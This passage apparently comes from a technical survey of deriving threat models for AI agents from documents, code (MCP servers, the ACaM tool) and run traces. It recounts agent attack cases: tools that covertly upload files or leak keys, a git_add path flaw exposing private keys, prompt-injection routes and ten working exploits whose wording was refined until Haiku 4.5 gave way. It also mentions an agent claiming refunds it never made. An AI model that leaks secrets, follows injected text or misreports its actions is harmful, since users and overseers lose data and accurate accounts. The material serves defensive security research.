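ThreMoLIA then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. The program converts each passage to a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the query the same way and gives the model only the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness between a query vector q and a passage vector d is the cosine, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Jedrzejewski and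 colleagues warn that with too many passages, important details get lost, or the text exceeds the model's input limit and is partly cut off.

Retrieval works better for answering a question than for listing facts. A search for "what can the agent send outside the shop?" may miss a ticket titled "Dana wants a copy of every refund on her private address", although that ticket adds a data flow. To list facts, it is safer to have the model read every passage once and to use retrieval only to fetch context, such as the paragraph that explains who Dana is. The model then has to process more text, but a small company's documents are short enough for this. A company the size of Ericsson might have to be selective.

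### A fixed form for each fact

The prompt contains the passages, instructions and a schema, which is a fixed form that every answer must fit. One entry for the repair shop might look like this:

```
fact:    canCall(mailAgent, issueRefund)
basis:   stated
source:  design document, version 3, section 2
quote:   "It can refund up to £50."
date:    4 March
```

A program can check much about such an entry without interpreting its meaning. *LLM-based Privacy Specification and Data Flow Diagram Derivation for Privacy Analysis* (Gehrig, 2026), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a pipeline that turns written requirements into data flow diagrams and relies heavily on such checks. A model first looks for ambiguous wording and rewrites the requirements. It then groups them into processes, data stores and external entities, and works out the data flows. A fixed script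 writes the diagram file.

After each of the model's steps, a program checks the output against the schema. If it finds errors, it sends the error messages to the model, which tries again, by default up to three times. The program also rejects any grouping that leaves out a requirement without marking it as unassigned. Gehrig notes that these checks do not test whether the content is true.

The first step shows how a schema can cause a model to invent details. The prompt tells the model to act as a hostile requirements analyst who treats every vague term as a serious problem. The model raises questions about the text and, because the pipeline is fully automatic, also answers them. The schema does not allow answers such as "It depends". In Gehrig's example of a flight-booking app, one requirement is that a credit card app on the customer's phone retrieves the stored card data and, once the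 customer confirms, sends the payment details to the airline. In the rewritten version, the card data is stored in a protected vault, the customer confirms with biometrics or a passcode, and the app generates a signed authorization token. These defences are sensible, but none of them are in the original text. Gehrig prints the added details in a different colour and acknowledges that they may not match the real system.

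The additions then become parts of the diagram. Five of its 13 elements have no counterpart in the original requirements: a cache of flight offers, a store for booking sessions, a ledger of commissions, a payment service and a banking interface. Seven of the 19 data flows start or end at one of these five. The diagram also omits the travel agency, which receives the commission according to the original text.

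A schema for facts should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer, and any unanswered questions should go to a person. *xDECAF* (2026) describes similar work in progress on the analysis tool for which Gehrig's pipeline produces diagrams. Language models draft diagrams from requirements, and questions being added to the tool's editor will guide experts in filling in details relevant to threats.

### Names, sources and contradictions

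The same agent may be called "the assistant" in the design document, "mailbot" in the tickets and "support agent" on the diagram. Unless the pipeline merges these names, they can break an attack path, as the misspelt names in ATAG's printed facts can. Jedrzejewski and colleagues expect problems with company-specific terms, which a model can't know in advance.

Merging too much is also harmful. Suppose the shop has a live bookings database and a copy for testing, and only the live one checks passwords. If the pipeline treats them as one database, the threat model will wrongly show that the copy checks passwords too. A sensible compromise is for the language model to suggest merges and a person to confirm them, with the confirmed merges stored in a list of aliases that later runs reuse.

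Provenance is the record of where a fact came from, in this case the document, version and passage. If the model has to quote the passage, a program can search the document for the quotation and reject the entry if it isn't there. This check takes little compute and catches sources the model has made up. It does not establish that the quotation supports the fact. For example, "It can refund up to £50" is a genuine quotation, but it would be poor evidence that the payment company enforces the limit.

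Provenance also fails if it points to the wrong version of the text. Gehrig's pipeline records which requirement each element came from, and links the commission ledger to the fourth one. The rewritten version of that requirement describes a ledger, but the original says only that the airline automatically pays the travel agency a commission. A reviewer who follows the link to the rewritten text would find the ledger and approve it, so provenance should always lead back to words that a person wrote.

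A program can easily find some contradictions. If the design document gives the refund limit as £50 and a ticket gives it as £100, the two facts have the same predicate but different values, and there can be only one limit. Finding other contradictions requires understanding the text. According to the shop's paragraph, customer details stay in the database, but the assistant also answers questions about bookings by mail, so some details must leave. The writer probably meant that the shop keeps no second copy. A model can flag a conflict like this, but neither the model nor a simple rule such as a majority vote should resolve it. In a majority vote, three wiki pages copied from the same old document would outweigh one correct ticket.

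In the 2025 plan, ThreMoLIA's last component, quality assurance, would check the format of the output, run tests and give the threat model a "health score". The tests are metamorphic, meaning they compare the outputs for two related inputs, so they do not need a known right answer. For example, renaming the bookings database in every document should change nothing in the facts except that name.

A similar test could expose facts that the model supplied itself. A reviewer would delete the sentence about refunds and run the pipeline again. If "the agent can issue refunds" is still on the list and no other passage supports it, the model supplied it. Jedrzejewski and colleagues do not propose this test, and they say the field still lacks established measures of a threat model's quality. In the version that Adamov and colleagues tested, a language model looks for hallucinated threats and removes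 them from the report. It would be better to mark doubtful facts than to delete them, so that a reviewer can still see them.

### How accurate the extraction is

Gehrig also tested the quality of the diagrams. Twenty people, mostly students, drew a data flow diagram from a short description of an imaginary online bookshop with five requirements. The pipeline, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, produced four diagrams from the same description. Twelve of the participants then rated two human diagrams and two of the pipeline's from 1 to 5, without being told which were which, and ticked the kinds of error they saw.

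| | Human diagrams (15) | Pipeline diagrams (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average completeness | 3.96 | 2.46 |
| Average correctness | 3.62 | 2.92 |
| Reviews reporting a missing element | 7 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Reviews reporting an invented element | 5 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Reviews reporting a syntactic error | 2 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Syntactic errors were rare, so the schema checks seem to have worked. The problems were in the content, where the pipeline left out some elements of a description that fits on one page. Missing elements matter most for a threat model.

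These are opinions, though, and weaker evidence than they look. A proper accuracy test would report precision (the share of proposed facts that are true) and recall (the share of true facts that the pipeline proposed). Gehrig had no answer key, so could not calculate either. The raters also hardly agreed about the pipeline's diagrams. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.065 for completeness and 0.097 for correctness. Values below 0.667 normally count as unreliable. Each rater had also drawn a diagram of the bookshop and may have preferred diagrams that resembled their own.

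Another odd result is that diagrams by self-described experts scored 2.33 for completeness, while those by novices scored 4.70. The expert figure rests on three ratings and may be noise, but the result gives some reason to doubt the scale. The counts of missing elements are somewhat better evidence. Pairs of raters agreed 78% of the time on whether a pipeline diagram had any missing elements, though they may have had different elements in mind.

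The four pipeline diagrams also differed a lot from each other, even with the same input and settings. The best averaged 3.17 for completeness and 3.67 for correctness, close to the human diagrams. The worst averaged 1.83 and 2.33. A team could run the extraction several times and look more closely at facts that appear in only some of the runs. Gehrig suggests a similar comparison as a future extension. Comparing runs won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

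Gehrig describes the generation of data flow diagrams as relatively little studied, and the earlier work covered in the thesis is inconclusive. In one study, three experts rated diagrams that language models had drawn from user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants). GPT-4 did best, and the diagrams consistently scored higher for completeness than for correctness, the opposite of what Gehrig found for the pipeline. Another tool, PILLAR, draws diagrams from text or images and looks for privacy threats in them, but its developers did not evaluate the diagrams. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.3-Codex, but results from one bookshop are not enough to predict how any of them would handle a few hundred contradictory tickets.

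A more useful test would measure how extraction errors affect the analysis. Gehrig suggests checking whether an analysis tool finds the right violations in an extracted diagram. *xDECAF* comes with more than 20 diagrams whose violations are known. If someone wrote ordinary design documents for these systems, a model could extract new diagrams from them, and the violations the tool then missed would show which missing facts mattered.

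### What documents get wrong

Companies are already using language models for this work. A team from Amazon and the travel company TUI described how TUI does threat modelling for more than 100 teams with Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, found many of its design decisions interesting. The number of teams shows how widely the tool is used, but not whether the facts it extracts are true. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, has also released a preview of a product that reads design documents or source code to work out the architecture, data flows and trust boundaries, and then lists threats.

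Even if a model extracted every fact perfectly, its output would have the same faults as the documents. People writing documentation leave out what all their colleagues know. When the software company Matillion tried an AI threat modelling tool, the tool had little information about the company's own services, so each team spent much of its time describing services other than the one it wanted to analyse. Matillion planned to write standard descriptions that teams could reuse. That should save time, but an error in a shared description would affect every threat model that used it.

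TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI* lists data flows between components, external dependencies, trust boundaries and run-time behaviour as things people tend to miss without detailed documentation. These are much of what a threat model needs. The article recommends using AI to generate the missing documentation. This may help if the AI works from the source code. If it fills the gaps from general knowledge, its guesses end up in an official document, and the next extraction will label them as stated in the documentation.

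Design documents often describe intentions in the present tense, so "Dana approves anything larger" may describe how refunds work today or what the shop hoped for when it planned the agent. Tickets give better clues, because an open ticket to "add approval for large refunds" suggests that the approval doesn't exist yet. A closed ticket is weaker evidence that it does exist, since people also close tickets when they abandon the work. The schema should record whether the source describes something planned or built, with "unclear" as an option. It is safest to treat a defence marked "unclear" as absent until someone has checked.

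The sources contradict one another partly because different people wrote them for different readers. A sales page might read "staff review every refund", while the developers' notes list refunds under £50 as automatic. The sales page may predate the agent, so neither writer was necessarily careless.

Documents also don't show when their contents stopped being true. The date in the entry above, 4 March, is when somebody wrote the passage, and the refund limit may have changed the next day. Even the date of the last edit can mislead, because correcting a spelling mistake makes a whole page look recent. The pipeline can sort facts by age and send questions about the oldest defences first, but an old fact may still be true, and last week's design document may describe something that nobody has built.

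## Checking descriptions against code

Code is better evidence than a design document because the code is what runs. But other people probably wrote some of the repair shop's tools, and the easiest thing to read about an outside tool is its written description. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a short description in ordinary language. The agent's language model uses this text to decide which tool to call, without receiving the code. A language model building a threat model could take its facts from the same text, but MCP doesn't check that a description matches the code.

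### What a description can leave out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a description-code inconsistency by comparing two pairs of sets. Φ_claim contains the functions in the description and Φ_act those in the code. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act do the same for effects on the surroundings, such as changing a file or sending data out. A tool is inconsistent if

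Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

The functions have to match in both directions. For effects, the description only has to cover everything the code does, so a warning about an effect that never happens doesn't count as an inconsistency.

If a tool does something its description doesn't mention, any threat model based on that description will miss an attack step. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's own machine but instead uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message back but also added a secret key to the reply.

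A tool's description can also describe a function that the code lacks, and that function may be a defence. According to one tool's description, a user had to approve every order before it went to a currency exchange. The code submitted orders directly. A threat model based on that description would include a defence that doesn't exist.

Most of these errors can happen without an attacker, such as when programmers change the code and forget to update the description. The Python toolkit for MCP servers can also use the comment at the top of a function as its description, so the agent may read a note written for colleagues.

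A description can also be accurate but leave out too much. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks versions of files, had a tool called git_add, which marks files for the next saved version. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *My Credentials, Please* that the tool accepted files from outside the project folder. An attacker who could influence the file name could get the agent to add a private key and then display it with a second tool that shows pending changes. The description stated no limit on which files git_add could add. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

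### How often descriptions and code disagree

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *ACaM* that descriptions and code didn't match in 10% to 13% of cases in recent research. The two figures come from different studies, one counting tools and the other servers.

The 10% is from Shi and colleagues, who examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program collects the code that each tool can reach within three calls and gives that code and the tool's description to a language model. It asks the model once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent, and a third prompt settles any disagreement. On 400 tools that people had checked, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it flagged were false alarms.

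The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.9% of the total. Another 2,170 had no description, and excluding them raises the share to 11.2%. About 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the cases, so one bad description is a good reason to check the same server's other tools.

The true share is probably somewhat higher. The 400 checked tools included 200 that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and 5 of the 200 it had passed were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, the program missed about 380, and the share among tools with descriptions rises to about 13%. Its recall would then be about 83% across the whole collection, compared with 97% on the checked sample. These estimates are rough because they are based on only five cases.

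The 13% comes from *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which examined 10,240 servers. The study used a model to list the features in each server's code and in its README and manifest files, then measured how many of the code's features the text covered. In 1,393 servers, the text covered less than about 80%. The cut-off matters a lot, because another 3,544 servers fell between 80% and full coverage. The study also ignored features that the text described but the code lacked, so it would not have counted the missing approval step. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 tools that people had confirmed were inconsistent.

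Studies of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, reported much higher figures. In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people review the 500 most downloaded skills on one public site and found 259 inconsistent. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) automatically compared lists of 29 capabilities and found a difference in 80% of 49,943 skills. Their classifier attributed 81% of the differences it labelled to oversight and 19% to hostile intent.

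These figures depend mostly on what each team decided to count. Meng and colleagues found 442 mismatches, including some in a second set of skills built to test attacks. Only 41 were behaviour that the description left out, and in 218 the package didn't do something it was supposed to do. None of the four studies reports the share of tools with an undisclosed attack step or a missing defence, which would be the useful figure for a threat model. But even the lowest of the reported figures is too high to justify copying facts from descriptions without checking the code.

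### Static analysis and a language model

Static analysis examines a program's code by fixed procedures, without running it. It can reliably follow data through a long series of calls, but it can't identify what the code is for. Santra and colleagues give the example of two branches, one that depends on `user.role` and one on `user.lang`. Static analysis treats them the same, although only the first controls privileges. A language model can easily tell them apart, but it misses steps in long chains of calls and tends to accept a tool's description as true.

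ACaM, which Santra and colleagues built at IBM Research and Penn State, combines the two. Static analysis settles everything it can from the code, and a language model fills in what remains. Their running example is an agent with two tools, slightly shortened here:

```
STATE = {}     # memory that both tools share

# Description: Return headlines for a topic.
def get_news(topic):
    STATE["lang"] = "en"
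    STATE["token"] = os.getenv("NEWS_API_TOKEN")
    reply = requests.get(NEWS_URL,
        params={"q": topic, "key": STATE["token"]})
    return reply.text

# Description: Sync the user's preferences.
def sync_prefs():
    requests.post(PREFS_URL, json=STATE)
    return "synced"
```

One tool needs a token, a kind of password, to fetch the news, and it keeps a copy in `STATE`. Another sends everything in `STATE` to a service that stores preferences. Each tool seems reasonable on its own, but if the agent calls the first and then the second, the preferences service receives a token it doesn't need.

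### The graph and its labels

ACaM first turns the code into a graph with two kinds of node. Components are pieces of program logic: the agent's control loop, its tools and their helper functions. Conduits are channels that carry data into or out of a function, such as files, shared memory and network calls. The example's four conduits are the environment variable that holds the token, the shared `STATE`, and the connections to the news and preferences services. Edges show which components read or write each conduit. The language model inside the agent gets its own node because it passes data between tools.

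Fixed rules recognise the conduits in common libraries. For each codebase, a language model reviews these rules in a single call and adds missing ones, such as rules for a company's own storage library. If the model invents a conduit, the rule for it matches nothing in the code and has no effect.

Each conduit then gets a taint label, which records how sensitive its data is. The labels have an order, PUBLIC < INTERNAL < SECRET. Fixed rules assign one label to a conduit d, the model proposes another, and ACaM keeps the higher:

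label(d) = max(rule's label, model's label)

The model can therefore raise a label but never lower one. It can change INTERNAL to SECRET if it recognises passwords in an innocently named file, but if it wrongly believes that a password is harmless, the rule's SECRET label stays. At this step, the model's mistakes can cause false alarms but can't hide a secret that the rules have found. In the example, the rules alone label the token SECRET because of its name, both network connections PUBLIC, and `STATE` INTERNAL.

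The model can remove something only when it reviews the conduit rules. The prompt lets it mark a candidate as a false positive, which removes that conduit from the graph. This happens before static analysis has established any facts, so it doesn't break the rule that the model cannot override them. But a wrong rejection could hide a leak from every later step, so a cautious user would keep a list of the rejected candidates and read it.

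### Nineteen properties

ACaM next gives every component a form with the same 19 core properties:

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Data access (9) | Reads secrets; writes secrets; reads shared memory; writes shared memory; reads files; writes files; reads a database or similar store; writes one; encrypts, signs or hashes data |
| External reach (4) | Makes network calls; receives outside input; starts other programs; runs generated code |
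| Propagation (4) | Passes a secret to another component; returns a secret to its caller; may leak a secret to the outside; overall label of its output |
| Effect on the model (2) | Behaves differently depending on privileges; lets untrusted data into the agent's memory |

Eighteen of these properties have the value YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and all start as UNKNOWN. The output label takes a taint label instead. Three similar propagation properties record different stages of a leak. A secret might pass from one component to another, then into a tool's return value, before leaving the system.

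A fixed list will miss some patterns specific to one agent, so a model also reads all the components together and proposes extra properties. In the example, it proposes that a secret is relayed through shared memory, a property called "relay" below. ACaM treats this property as unconfirmed until later steps determine whether it holds.

### Static analysis, then the model, then static analysis

Static analysis now follows the labels through the code, analysing each component that writes to a conduit before the components that read from it. At `get_news`, it detects a SECRET token going into `STATE` and raises that conduit's label from INTERNAL to SECRET. When it reaches `sync_prefs`, it has already established that this tool reads a secret and that `get_news` put it there. If two components each read what the other writes, neither can come first, and by default ACaM leaves both out of the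 sequence. None of the agents in the study had such a loop.

Each entry in `STATE` has its own label, so the language setting doesn't become secret because the token is stored beside it. ACaM also records separately which data is untrusted, because a single scale of secrecy would lose that information. For example, a web page written by an attacker is PUBLIC, the lowest label. If a program combined the page with a password and kept only the higher label, nobody could tell afterwards that part of the data came from an untrusted source.

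Static analysis then fills in and locks every value it can determine from a component's own code. For example, `get_news` reads a SECRET environment variable, so its "reads secrets" value is locked to YES. `sync_prefs` reads a secret only because of what another component did, so its value stays open.

Next, the model fills in the open values for one component at a time. The prompt includes the locked values and an instruction not to change them. After each call, ACaM recalculates the locked values from the code in case the model has changed them. Static analysis then works out whatever follows mechanically from the new answers.

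The model decides that `get_news` does not leak the token, because it sends it only to the news service, which needs it. `sync_prefs` leaks nothing by itself either, since sending preferences is its job. But it would leak a secret if another tool put one in `STATE`. The model cannot see the whole agent at this point, so it doesn't guess. It writes a condition, and the example needs two:

- φ₁: `get_news` writes data labelled SECRET, or higher, into `STATE`.
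- φ₂: `sync_prefs` may leak a secret.

The value "NO ∨ φ₁" means that the answer is no on the component's own evidence, but becomes yes if φ₁ is true.

### The leak that neither tool shows

In the last step, ACaM passes settled values along the graph and checks the open conditions. It repeats this until a round changes nothing. Static analysis has already found that `get_news` writes a SECRET into `STATE`, so φ₁ is true. That makes "may leak a secret" YES for `sync_prefs`, which makes φ₂ true.

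| Component | Property | After the model's answers | After propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_news` | Reads secrets | YES | YES |
| `get_news` | May leak a secret | NO | NO |
| `get_news` | Relay | NO ∨ φ₂ | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | Reads secrets | NO ∨ φ₁ | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | May leak a secret | NO ∨ φ₁ | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | Relay | NO ∨ φ₁ | YES |

Values can only move from open to settled, so the process always ends. Any condition still open at the end becomes UNKNOWN, which is safer than treating missing evidence as a NO.

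A search program then looks for paths that match nine families of dangerous patterns, much as MulVAL's rules combine facts into attacks. Patterns in one family start at a SECRET conduit and end outside the system. This family matches the path from the environment variable through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences service. A check that compared each tool with its own description could easily pass both `get_news` and `sync_prefs`.

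Static analysis does not verify the model's own judgements. The NO for `get_news` depends on the model's judgement that the news service should have the token. If the address in `NEWS_URL` belonged to an attacker, that judgement would be wrong, but nothing in the code might contradict it. Wu and colleagues report a similar limit in their tool, which cannot distinguish a call to a skill's own service from a call to any other machine. It makes sense for a person to check the destination when the model classifies sending a secret there as legitimate.

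### How well the combination works

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public repositories, with about six tools each on average. To measure accuracy, they filled in the correct core properties by hand for 24 versions of ten of these agents. Ten were the unmodified originals, and the other 14 were copies with one or two hidden leaks added but the same tool descriptions.

The main score is macro-F1. For each kind of answer, such as YES, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 values should be NO and 10 should be YES, and a program answers NO every time. It is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is about 0.95 for NO and 0 for YES, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

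| | ACaM | Static analysis alone | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 for properties | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| Score for reconstructing leaks | 0.980 | 0.342 (Pysa, an existing tool) | 0.903 |
| Chain of steps incomplete or wrong | 7% | not given | 40% |
| Average cost per agent | $0.77 | $0 | $0.42 |
| Average time per agent | 57 seconds | 5 seconds | 112 seconds |

The 0.814 is a generous figure for the model-only approach because Santra and colleagues used the best of 12 results for each agent, from trying six prompting methods with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. A user wouldn't know in advance which combination of method and model to choose.

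Static analysis alone comes close to the full system, and the difference comes mainly from three of the 24 agents. On those three, two of which are versions of the same agent, static analysis alone scores between 0.43 and 0.69. On the other 21, it averages 0.98, about 0.01 below ACaM. The model therefore helps a lot on only a few agents, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones, so it still seems worth running the model on all of them.

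The second test used the 14 altered agents. For each planted leak, a method had to give seven facts, including which tool starts the leak, which secret escapes, the order of the steps and where the data leaves. Each correct fact earned one point and each partly correct fact earned half a point, and the score was the total divided by seven. Language models alone did well on most of the facts. They usually named the secret and where the data left but omitted intermediate steps, and they missed the full chain 40% of the time, averaged over all their runs. ACaM missed it 7% of the time, because it reads the steps from the graph.

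A threat model needs to include the steps in between, because a defence often belongs at one of them. In the news example, a developer who knew only that the token reaches the preferences service might block that service. The full chain shows that keeping the token out of `STATE` is enough.

ACaM's macro-F1 differed little between models, at 0.982 with Opus 4.8 and 0.952 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 15 runs with Sonnet 4.6, between 0.5% and 2% of the property values changed from one run to the next. For an agent with ten components, which has 190 core values, that means up to about four changed values. Someone comparing two versions could mistake these for changes in the system.

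These results are good, but the same team designed the properties, planted the leaks and wrote the answer key. In every planted leak, a secret travels from a source to an exit, which is the kind of leak ACaM's designers had in mind, and the most important real flaws may look quite different.

### Findings in unmodified agents

Santra and colleagues also ran ACaM on all 43 agents as they had found them. It reported 123 paths in the most serious class, which run code or expose credentials, and about 1,800 less serious ones. People read all 123 and confirmed that the paths exist in the code, which doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker could use them.

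For the other 1,800, a separate call to Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each path was real. It accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium ones. These rates may overstate ACaM's accuracy, because Sonnet 4.6 also fills in ACaM's properties by default, so the verifier may share its mistakes. Nearly 1,700 of these paths are routes for prompt injection through something the agent reads. Almost any agent that reads outside text has this weakness, so the threat model would be easier to use if it grouped these paths by the tool that lets the text in, instead of listing dozens of separate entries.

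Ten working attacks on nine of the 43 agents are the strongest evidence that ACaM finds real flaws. Six let the attacker run arbitrary code. Two of those six need no decision by a language model, because the agent runs the attacker's code while loading a tampered file at startup. The team first tried the attacks on a small model with little safety training. Haiku 4.5 resisted blunt attempts, but all ten attacks worked on it with subtler wording. The attacks don't show how many flaws ACaM misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these agents.

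### Code that the analysis cannot read

ACaM analyzes only Python code. It doesn't cover tools that run on someone else's server, compiled components without source code, or code that rewrites itself after deployment. It also assumes that attackers disguise malicious code with a harmless description rather than write code to defeat the analysis. ACaM generally marks code UNKNOWN when it can't determine what the code does, and a threat model should keep these cases as open questions.

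If a program builds a file's name while running, ACaM cannot tell which file it will open, so it labels the file's data INTERNAL even though the file could hold passwords. Santra and colleagues accept these misses because labelling every such file SECRET would cause too many false alarms.

ACaM is more cautious about defences. It records functions that clean or filter data, but never lowers a label because of them, since whether a filter is good enough depends on where the data goes next. It also assumes that once any tool's output reaches the language model, every tool the model can call may receive it. A threat model built this way will include some attacks that a filter already stops, and a person has to decide which ones those are.

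### What the code does not contain

The repair shop's refund tool reads a payment key from an environment variable. Static analysis can show everywhere the key goes, but not what the key permits. The payment company's settings might limit it to refunds of £50 or allow it to empty the account, and the code would be the same either way. The code also doesn't show whose mailbox the agent reads, or whether a contractor who left in the spring can still log in to the payment company's website.

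Some settings are in files that a program can check. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool that checks both the code and MCP configuration files for exposed credentials and risky outside components. This covers more of the system than checking the code alone, although the configuration file in the repository may not be the one in use.

Whether a tool's behaviour counts as a flaw can depend on its settings. Huang and colleagues call a tool t unsafe if Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d), where Reach(t) is all the file access that an attacker can obtain through the tool and B(t; d) is the access that its description and deployment d justify. The deployment includes the launch settings and the user's chosen workspace folder, so reading a file in the next folder may be normal for one user and a leak for another, even when the code is identical.

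To test this, they placed fake credentials outside the permitted area and ran each suspect tool three times. A hostile request had to reveal the credentials when the tool ran without restrictions, an ordinary request had to work when it ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment), and the hostile request had to fail in the sandbox. They confirmed 150 cases, most of them this way. A language model had helped work out where each boundary lay, but they did not measure how often it was right. Someone who knows the deployment should confirm the boundary before it goes into the threat model as a fact.

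*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its users' instructions, the documents it retrieves, its memory and messages from other agents. Much of this exists only once the agent is running.

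## Learning facts from observed agent behaviour

According to the repair shop's design document, customer details stay in the bookings database. Nobody can confirm that from the code, because the language model generates the text of each mail at run time. But after the agent has worked for a week, its records show what it sent. A log is a list of events that a program writes down as they happen, and a trace is the log of one agent run, from the incoming request to the last action. In 2021, Van Landuyt and colleagues proposed deriving threat models from such records, and a language model can now read them and propose facts.

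### What a trace contains

An agent's language model keeps no memory between calls. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes how each call gives the model a complete context, made up of the messages so far, the results of earlier tool calls and the definitions of the available tools. The model returns text, a tool call or both. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. A trace that stores the context and output of every call therefore contains all the text the model had when it chose each action.

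Suppose a customer writes to the repair shop to ask when her bicycle will be ready. The records of that run might support these facts:

| Record | At the repair shop | Proposed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's standing instructions and the customer's mail | Strangers can send text to the agent |
| Tool call and arguments | Look up booking 118 | The agent can look up bookings |
| Tool result | Her name, phone number and collection date | A lookup returns phone numbers |
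| Tool call and arguments | Send mail to the customer, with the date and her phone number | Booking details can leave the shop by mail |
| Network activity | A connection to an outside mail company | The mail company receives booking details |

The mail to the customer alone shows that the design document is wrong. It also shows that the agent sends mail itself rather than only writing drafts for staff, a question the document left open.

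An ordinary script can extract many of these facts, because tool calls are already structured data. A language model helps when the evidence is in free text. For example, if the database has "14 October" and the email has "next Tuesday", a script that compares strings will miss that one came from the other.

Network records come from the operating system or a firewall, and they matter because a tool's code can contact machines that never appear in the model's context. For example, Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter that uploaded files. The model's side of the trace would contain only the request to convert a file and the result.

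The records also differ in how much they prove. An agent may write "I have refunded you" without having done so. A call to the refund tool shows that it tried, and the payment company's reply shows whether the refund went through. A fact taken from a trace should therefore include whether the action succeeded, along with the date and model version.

### From a log line to a graph

*OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to turn log lines into facts. It works on ordinary system logs, but the same steps would suit an agent's trace. The facts must fit an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of thing that may appear and the relations allowed between them. The central kind is an event, meaning one log line. Each event links to the device or application that logged it and to parameters such as a time, a user, a file, a network address or a command.

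OntoLogX first searches its database for log lines similar to the new one and gives the model their graphs as examples. It searches by both meaning and exact words, then picks examples that resemble the new line but not each other. The model fills in a structured form, and a program checks in three stages that the form is readable, that the graph obeys the ontology's rules, and that there is exactly one event with no duplicate nodes or links to things that don't exist. If a check fails, the program sends the errors back to the model to correct, up to three times. If the result still fails, the program stores an empty graph.

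An empty graph keeps malformed data out of the database, but in a threat model it would look the same as an event with nothing in it. Keeping the log line in a list of uninterpreted events would be better.

The checks cover only the form of a graph, not its meaning, as an example printed by Cotti and colleagues shows. In the log line, a machine at the internal address 192.168.231.180 asks for the address of a host at cloudfront.net, a service outside the network. The resulting graph breaks none of the rules just described, but it has a single network address node with the outside host's name and the internal machine's address, as if they were the same computer. In a threat model, this node would put an outside host inside the network. The graph also gives the year as 2022, which is not in the log line but is plausible because the data set came out in early 2022.

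To measure accuracy, the team wrote correct graphs by hand for 70 varied log lines. They kept ten as examples, used ten to refine the prompt and tested on the other 50, running each of eight models ten times. They counted triples, which are single statements such as "event 3 was logged by source 3". These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model overall:

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rules broken |
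|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.8% |
| Structured form | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.2% |
| Structured form and corrections | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| The same, with hand-made examples | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.8% |
| The same, with earlier output as examples too | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.8% |

The share of broken rules was 0.8% both when a third of the triples were correct and when four fifths were, so a graph that passes the checks may still be mostly wrong. The correction rounds barely improved Sonnet 4's results, but they helped models that struggled with the form, such as Llama 3.3, whose F1 rose from 0 to 0.40. Most of the remaining gain came from the examples, and about ten handmade ones worked nearly as well as a growing store of the program's own output.

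Even the best of these set-ups missed more than a fifth of the correct triples. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which is well over a year old.

Cotti and colleagues also had a language model judge how well each graph matched its log line. The judge gave Qwen3 Coder 0.93 out of 1 in a set-up where its F1 was only 0.46. The judge's instructions allowed extra information as long as nothing contradicted the log, so invented details barely lowered the score. A team that uses one model to approve another's facts should expect similar leniency.

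In the fullest of these set-ups, Sonnet 4 took about 291 seconds to process the 50 lines, or roughly six seconds per line. That is fast enough for a repair shop with a few hundred tool calls a day, but far too slow for a server that logs thousands of events a second.

### Connecting the steps of a run

OntoLogX stores a separate graph for each event. Looking up a booking and sending a mail are each harmless, so neither event alone shows customer data leaving the shop. OntoLogX later groups events into sessions and asks a model what an attacker was trying to do. On 161 sessions from a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attackers, this worked better than giving the model the raw logs, though the model sometimes mistook harmless activity such as listing files for spying. However, the output is only a label for the session, and a threat model needs the path between events, such as from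 the booking lookup to the mail.

Agent-BOM, the graph in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, links each stage of execution to the next. It also has links for an agent's tools and messages, and links between agents that share a context. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* contrasts Agent-BOM with AgentFlow, which recovers dependencies from the code alone.

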